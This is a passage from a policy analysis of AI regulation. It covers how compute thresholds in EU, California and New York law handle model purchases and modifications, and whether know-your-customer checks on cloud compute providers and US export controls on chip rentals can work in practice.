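Pistillo and Villalobos argue that few developers may take this route, because one that uses a thousand times more computation on every request will find it hard to serve many customers. That matters less to a company that uses its model privately on a few very valuable problems. The two also argue that, for mathematics and coding, the correction would cover hundreds of smaller models, more than regulators could easily watch. The correction would also be hard to apply because the amount of computation per request isn't fixed when training ends. A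 customer who downloads a model can decide later to run it for longer, so the developer could not know in advance whether the law covered the model.

Caputo argues more broadly that nearly every frontier AI law is based on the assumption that progress comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. By early 2025 that assumption was in doubt. Leading laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and data was becoming a constraint. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), of which leading models already used around 15 trillion. "Reasoning" models, however, kept improving. Caputo warns that if reasoning methods replaced larger runs as the source of progress, thresholds would miss the most important advances. Many more companies might also reach the frontier, too many for a regulator to follow informally.

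The second prediction had not come true by late 2026, when a few companies still led the field. The first is partly right. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning during training, and both the EU and the state laws count the computation this uses. But none of these laws counts the computation a finished model uses to answer customers.

Bommasani and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but think training computation may still work as an "initial filter", an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look. They advise against relying on it alone. A developer knows how much computation it will use before training starts, whereas test results come only after training and evidence of harm only after release. Data centre operators may also be able to check the figure. Outside checks matter because, as Bommasani and colleagues note from an earlier AI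 rule in New York, many companies may decide that a law does not apply to them if nobody else can verify the answer.

A compute threshold is only safe if regulators can also examine the models below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider evidence such as test results and the number of business users. It could use this power against a distilled model or a small model that reasons for a long time, if somebody noticed it. The Act also lets a developer above the threshold try to prove that its model is much less capable than the leading ones, but the developer must comply while the Commission decides.

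A model below 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls outside the definitions in California and New York, however capable it is. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

### What a purchase adds

If Corvid buys Pell's shares, the compute is easy to add up because all of Pell's training, before and after the sale, counts as Pell's own. If Corvid buys only the weights, the training is split between two companies.

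Suppose Pell trained a model with 9×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just below California's threshold, and sold the weights to Corvid, which then added 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP probably makes the result a frontier model, but it is unclear who its frontier developer is. California defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Pell did not use that much, and Corvid could argue that it didn't either, because it used only 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a court agreed, nobody would have any duties for the frontier model.

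A court could instead count Pell's training toward Corvid's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run. But then a student who briefly fine-tuned a freely available frontier model might also become a frontier developer, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted. Cooley does not settle the question, but advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. A legislature could avoid both results by counting the earlier computation only when a company has bought the full rights to a model or substantially changed it.

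The transfer clause in the first version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would not have helped here, because Pell was below the threshold and so had no large-developer status to pass on to a buyer.

A company could also benefit from this uncertainty without buying anything. Corvid might have one subsidiary train a model up to 9×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another finish it. Both state laws add together the revenue of affiliated companies, but neither expressly adds together their computation. New York defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so its officials could probably treat the two subsidiaries as one developer. SB 53 has no equivalent wording, but California could fix this by extending its attribution rule from revenue to computation.

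In the EU the total is clearer, because the computation used to train any existing weights always counts. It is harder to determine which company is responsible for the model. When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission normally treats the modifier as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original amount, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

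Suppose Pell releases a model trained with 8×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Corvid trains a copy with another 2.5×10<sup>24</sup>. The total is 1.05×10<sup>25</sup>, just above the EU threshold. Corvid added 31 per cent of the original compute, which is below the Commission's one-third test, so it would not normally be the provider. Pell had no part in the change that took the model over the threshold. The Commission calls its test "indicative" and could still decide that Corvid had changed the model enough to be responsible, or it could designate the model. Until it did either, Corvid could reasonably argue that it was not responsible. By Pistillo and Villalobos's measure, a modification half the size of Corvid's produces a real improvement.

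A company that passes the one-third mark when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

The one-third test makes the most sense when the original developer is still in business and can answer for its own training. If Pell sold its model outright and closed, Corvid would probably become the provider even if it barely changed the model, and would have to describe training it did not do. A careful buyer would therefore ask for Pell's computing records before paying.

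## Can a know-your-customer rule for computing power be satisfied on paper?

Compute thresholds mostly rely on developers to count their own training computation. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can also count the computation, because it bills by the hour. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require the provider to identify its customers and report the riskiest ones to the government. The idea comes from banking, where a firm may hold a complete file on a customer and still not know whose money it is handling.

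### How the checks would work

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed such a rule for the United States. It would apply to customers who rent about as much computation as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In 2023 only a handful of models were that large. If Corvid, the imaginary developer, wanted to rent that much, its provider would take four steps:

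1. Identify Corvid from its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors.
2. Find its beneficial owners, record their names, nationalities and home addresses, and check the details against government registers.
3. Add up the computation Corvid uses, and finish the checks before the total reaches the threshold.
4. Report Corvid to the government if it fits a high-risk description, and refuse service if the law bars it.

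The high-risk descriptions might include a customer whose source of money is unclear, or one that asks for far more computing power than the leading models needed.

The provider can convert chip-hours into operations without reading Corvid's data. The number of chips and the way they connect also give some idea of whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But Egan and Heim concede that a provider will find it hard to verify what a customer says it is doing, and some providers sell services designed so that they cannot see what customers are doing. If a developer uses two providers, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons, each would count only its own part of the work. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, though American competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other.

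The US Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 aimed more narrowly to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services. American providers would have to report only training runs that could give foreigners a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains. To identify foreign customers, providers would collect information including each customer's source of payment and internet addresses, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*.

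For customers who claimed to be American, the proposal would have required providers only to verify that claim. A licensing authority would therefore not have learned from these checks that a Californian company was training a model without a licence. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* points out that the proposal covered foreign firms that resell American cloud services but, on its face, not independent foreign providers.

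### An owner with 24 per cent

Suppose that Pell, the small laboratory, rents the chips. A holding company owns 40 per cent of Pell, and Corvid's founder owns 60 per cent of the holding company. The founder's indirect share of Pell is:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24 per cent

A provider that asks only for owners of 25 per cent or more would not learn the founder's name, even though the founder decides how the holding company votes and so controls 40 per cent of the votes in Pell. Multiplying the shares shows how much of Pell's profit would belong to the founder, but it is a poor measure of the founder's power.

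The 2024 proposal addressed this through its definition of a beneficial owner, which Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* quotes. The definition covers anyone who "exercises substantial control" over a customer, as well as anyone who "owns or controls" at least 25 per cent of it. Egan and Heim use the same definition, which comes from a Treasury rule on company ownership. The founder arguably controls the holding company's entire 40 per cent, and may have substantial control of Pell too. But a busy provider could reduce the definition to a form with one question about percentages.

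American export law has a rule that adds together the stakes of restricted owners, though the government has suspended it. The rule concerns the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that cannot receive certain American technology without a licence. Lowenstein Sandler's *One Year Suspension of End User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* explains that the rule extended these restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. A company covered this way then counted as a restricted owner itself.

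Now suppose that a listed company, rather than Corvid's founder, owns 60 per cent of the holding company, and a second listed company owns 15 per cent of Pell. Because a listed company owns more than half of the holding company, the holding company's full 40 per cent stake in Pell counts. The total is 40 + 15 = 55 per cent, so the restrictions apply to Pell. If the 40 per cent stake were instead multiplied by 60 per cent, it would count as 24 per cent, and the total would be only 39 per cent.

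| Who is behind Pell | Percentage test (25%, by multiplication) | Aggregation test (50%, restricted owners added together) | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One restricted owner, with 60% of a company that owns 40% of Pell | 24%; not reported | 40%; not covered | Covered if 40% of the votes is enough to direct Pell |
| The same owner, and another with 15% | 24% and 15%; neither reported | 55%; covered | Covered if either directs Pell, or if they act together |
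| A lender with no shares but a veto over Pell's borrowing and releases | 0%; not reported | 0%; not covered | Probably covered |

The control test comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, but its result depends on who owns the rest of the company. The founder's 40 per cent of Pell might give no control if a single rival owned the other 60 per cent, but would probably be enough to run the company if thousands of small investors owned it. A clerk can apply a percentage test in minutes, whereas the dispute over whether DISH controlled two small bidders lasted more than seven years. None of the three tests works if the registered owners are false, as BCCI's nominees were.

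A fixed percentage backed by a control test is the compromise that would suit California's SB 53. It would probably suit cloud providers too, as long as they had to ask about loans and vetoes.

### What the banks' checks have achieved

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce this rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Some customers then began to split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made that a crime in 1986.

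The reports do help investigators. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) found that about 16 per cent of the FBI's active investigations in the 2022 fiscal year were directly linked to at least one report from a bank or other financial business. But FinCEN has an interest in showing that its reports are useful, and a link does not prove that the report started or solved the case.

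International evaluations give more direct evidence of whether firms and governments comply only on paper. An April 2022 review by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's standards against money laundering, found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But while 52 per cent had the necessary laws for finding the real owners of companies, only 9 per cent met the FATF's requirements for making them work.

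Authorities also recover little criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that they seized or froze less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 per cent. The estimate is old and necessarily rough, and it leaves out criminals whom the checks deterred. Even so, it suggests that the checks fail to detect most criminal money.

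The Canadian bank TD had compliance staff and written policies throughout the period from January 2018 to April 2024. But when its American business pleaded guilty in 2024, the Department of Justice said that TD had not monitored 92 per cent of its transaction volume over that period, or about $18.3 trillion. TD paid about $3 billion in penalties.

The checks are expensive as well. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial firms spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. FinCEN's budget for 2024 was $229 million.

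A cloud provider would also lack an official record to check customers' answers against. In January 2024 FinCEN began collecting the names of companies' beneficial owners for a federal register, which Egan and Heim had expected to help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting. Banks still have to ask business customers about their owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that FinCEN has proposed changes to that duty, including how often banks must collect the information.

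### American law in December 2026

The 2024 proposal for cloud providers has not become a final rule, and FR Tracker's online record of it, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), shows no final version. The proposal relied on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the one behind the reports on AI training. The other, from January 2021, dealt with identifying foreign customers, and a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) still listed it among the government's steps against foreign hackers. Commerce could therefore probably finalize the identity-check requirement, but it would need a different legal basis for the training reports.

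Commerce published the half-ownership rule for listed companies on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November, after about six weeks in force. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. During the suspension, the restrictions apply only to companies and addresses on the list, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. A listed company's subsidiary may therefore be able to buy what its parent cannot. The difficulty is political rather than technical, since the Treasury has long applied a half-ownership rule to companies under financial sanctions.

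The suspension matters less for advanced chips, because a separate rule already required a licence to supply them to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, whether or not the parent is on a list.

That rule covered buying chips but not renting them. BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore let customers in China use chips that would have required a licence to ship there.

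The rule of November 2026 closes much of this gap, because it covers the chips in foreign data centres that serve such companies on a large scale. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence only if it has "knowledge" of these customers. If a data centre takes them on later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

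Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That many would take about ten months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, on the European Commission's assumptions about chip utilisation. The limit therefore covers customers well short of the frontier. BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one.

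The ownership test, which concerns only the customer's ultimate parent, is less strict than the limit on chips. If a Chinese company owned 60 per cent of a Singaporean company, which owned 40 per cent of a customer in Malaysia, the customer would probably not have a Chinese parent. BIS tells data centres and exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control", so they should discover the 40 per cent stake, but the rule doesn't make clear what they should do about it.

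Because the rule covers exports to data centres abroad, it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. Other controls forbid Americans from knowingly helping such a company train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but they would not cover most commercial training.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A company could not avoid it by failing to ask questions, because its definition of remote access includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis" (Bill Sponsor, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it at the end of July as still moving through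 Congress. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate's version in December 2025. The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If the bill passes, it will only give BIS the power to make rules. Because it is an export control law, it would not require anyone to identify an American developer.

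### Chips in foreign data centres

There are few publicly proven cases of companies using subsidiaries or foreign data centres to reach restricted chips. One reason is that renting was largely lawful before November 2026, so there was often no offence to prosecute. BIS now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements, a reading Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. The 90-day deadline suggests that officials think a number of data centres are serving these customers.

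The main named case is Megaspeed. International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reported on 23 November that the United States had restricted shipments to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies over suspicions that AI chips had gone to China. Members of Congress asked why the restrictions had taken so long. A listing does not require proof in court, and the accusation remains a suspicion. While the half-ownership rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically cover companies that Megaspeed owns.

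Courts have more often dealt with smuggling. In October 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

The government's advice to chip sellers relies heavily on documents that customers sign. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells sellers to examine a buyer's ownership, ask where its ultimate parent is based, and get a written statement from the data centre that it has enough power and cooling for the chips. A cloud company should confirm that it is not training models for customers based in China. BIS describes site visits and independent auditors as best practice, so they are optional.

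These statements have some value. A seller that ignores obvious warning signs can still be liable, because export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and prosecutors can use a false statement later. But a customer willing to break the export rules may also sign a false form. The electricity supply is much harder to fake, which is presumably why BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

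### Fewer customers than a bank

Banks have to sort customers by formula because they have so many. American financial firms file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, and FinCEN, which receives them, had funding for 350 staff in 2024. A know-your-customer rule for frontier training would involve far fewer cases. Egan and Heim name five companies that offered or used the most advanced computing power in 2023: Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. Few customers could afford to rent enough of it to train a frontier model.

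The purchases are also very large. Belfield expected the biggest training runs of 2030 to need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. That is 500 times the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny.

A cloud provider also has more time to act than a bank, because a transfer may be over in seconds but a frontier training run takes weeks or months. The provider can cut the customer off at any point during the run, whereas a chip that has left the country is difficult to recover. A customer turned away by an American provider may also go to one that tells the American government nothing. Egan and Heim therefore prefer monitored rentals to a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese companies. The case for monitored rentals is weaker when a customer finishes training before anyone discovers who owns it, because the customer can keep the model.

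Foreign providers are the first serious difficulty. Banking has the FATF, which publishes a list of high-risk countries and asks its members to take extra care with customers from them. Computing power has no comparable body. The United States has leverage over foreign data centres because their operators want American chips, and BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. But a provider that already has its chips, or can buy Chinese ones, has less to fear. Countries may also be reluctant to report their own companies' training runs to Washington.

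Privately owned data centres are a bigger problem for an AI licence. When Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no customer to identify. Egan and Heim suggest that companies with enough computing power of their own could keep the same records as cloud providers, but they leave the details to further research. A rule that covered only rented chips would miss some leading developers and give the others another reason to build their own data centres.

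Some developers rent computing power from companies that have invested in them. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Such a provider knows its customer well, but it would lose money if its report led a regulator to stop the customer's training run.

Belfield suggests audits that would rely less on the provider's honesty. An auditor could send a mathematical problem to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing. The same check could work in a developer's own data centre, provided the auditor knew the data centre existed and had a complete list of its chips.

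Because there are so few large customers, a government could also check their ownership itself. If Pell wanted to rent 20,000 H100s for four months, enough to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, officials in Arland could ask for its shareholder agreements and loan contracts before the provider switched the chips on. They would find the founder's 40 per cent of the votes and any veto Corvid held over Pell's releases. Providers could keep using a simple 25 per cent form for smaller customers. A developer with its own data centre would have to send the same documents directly to the regulator, since it would have no provider to ask for them.
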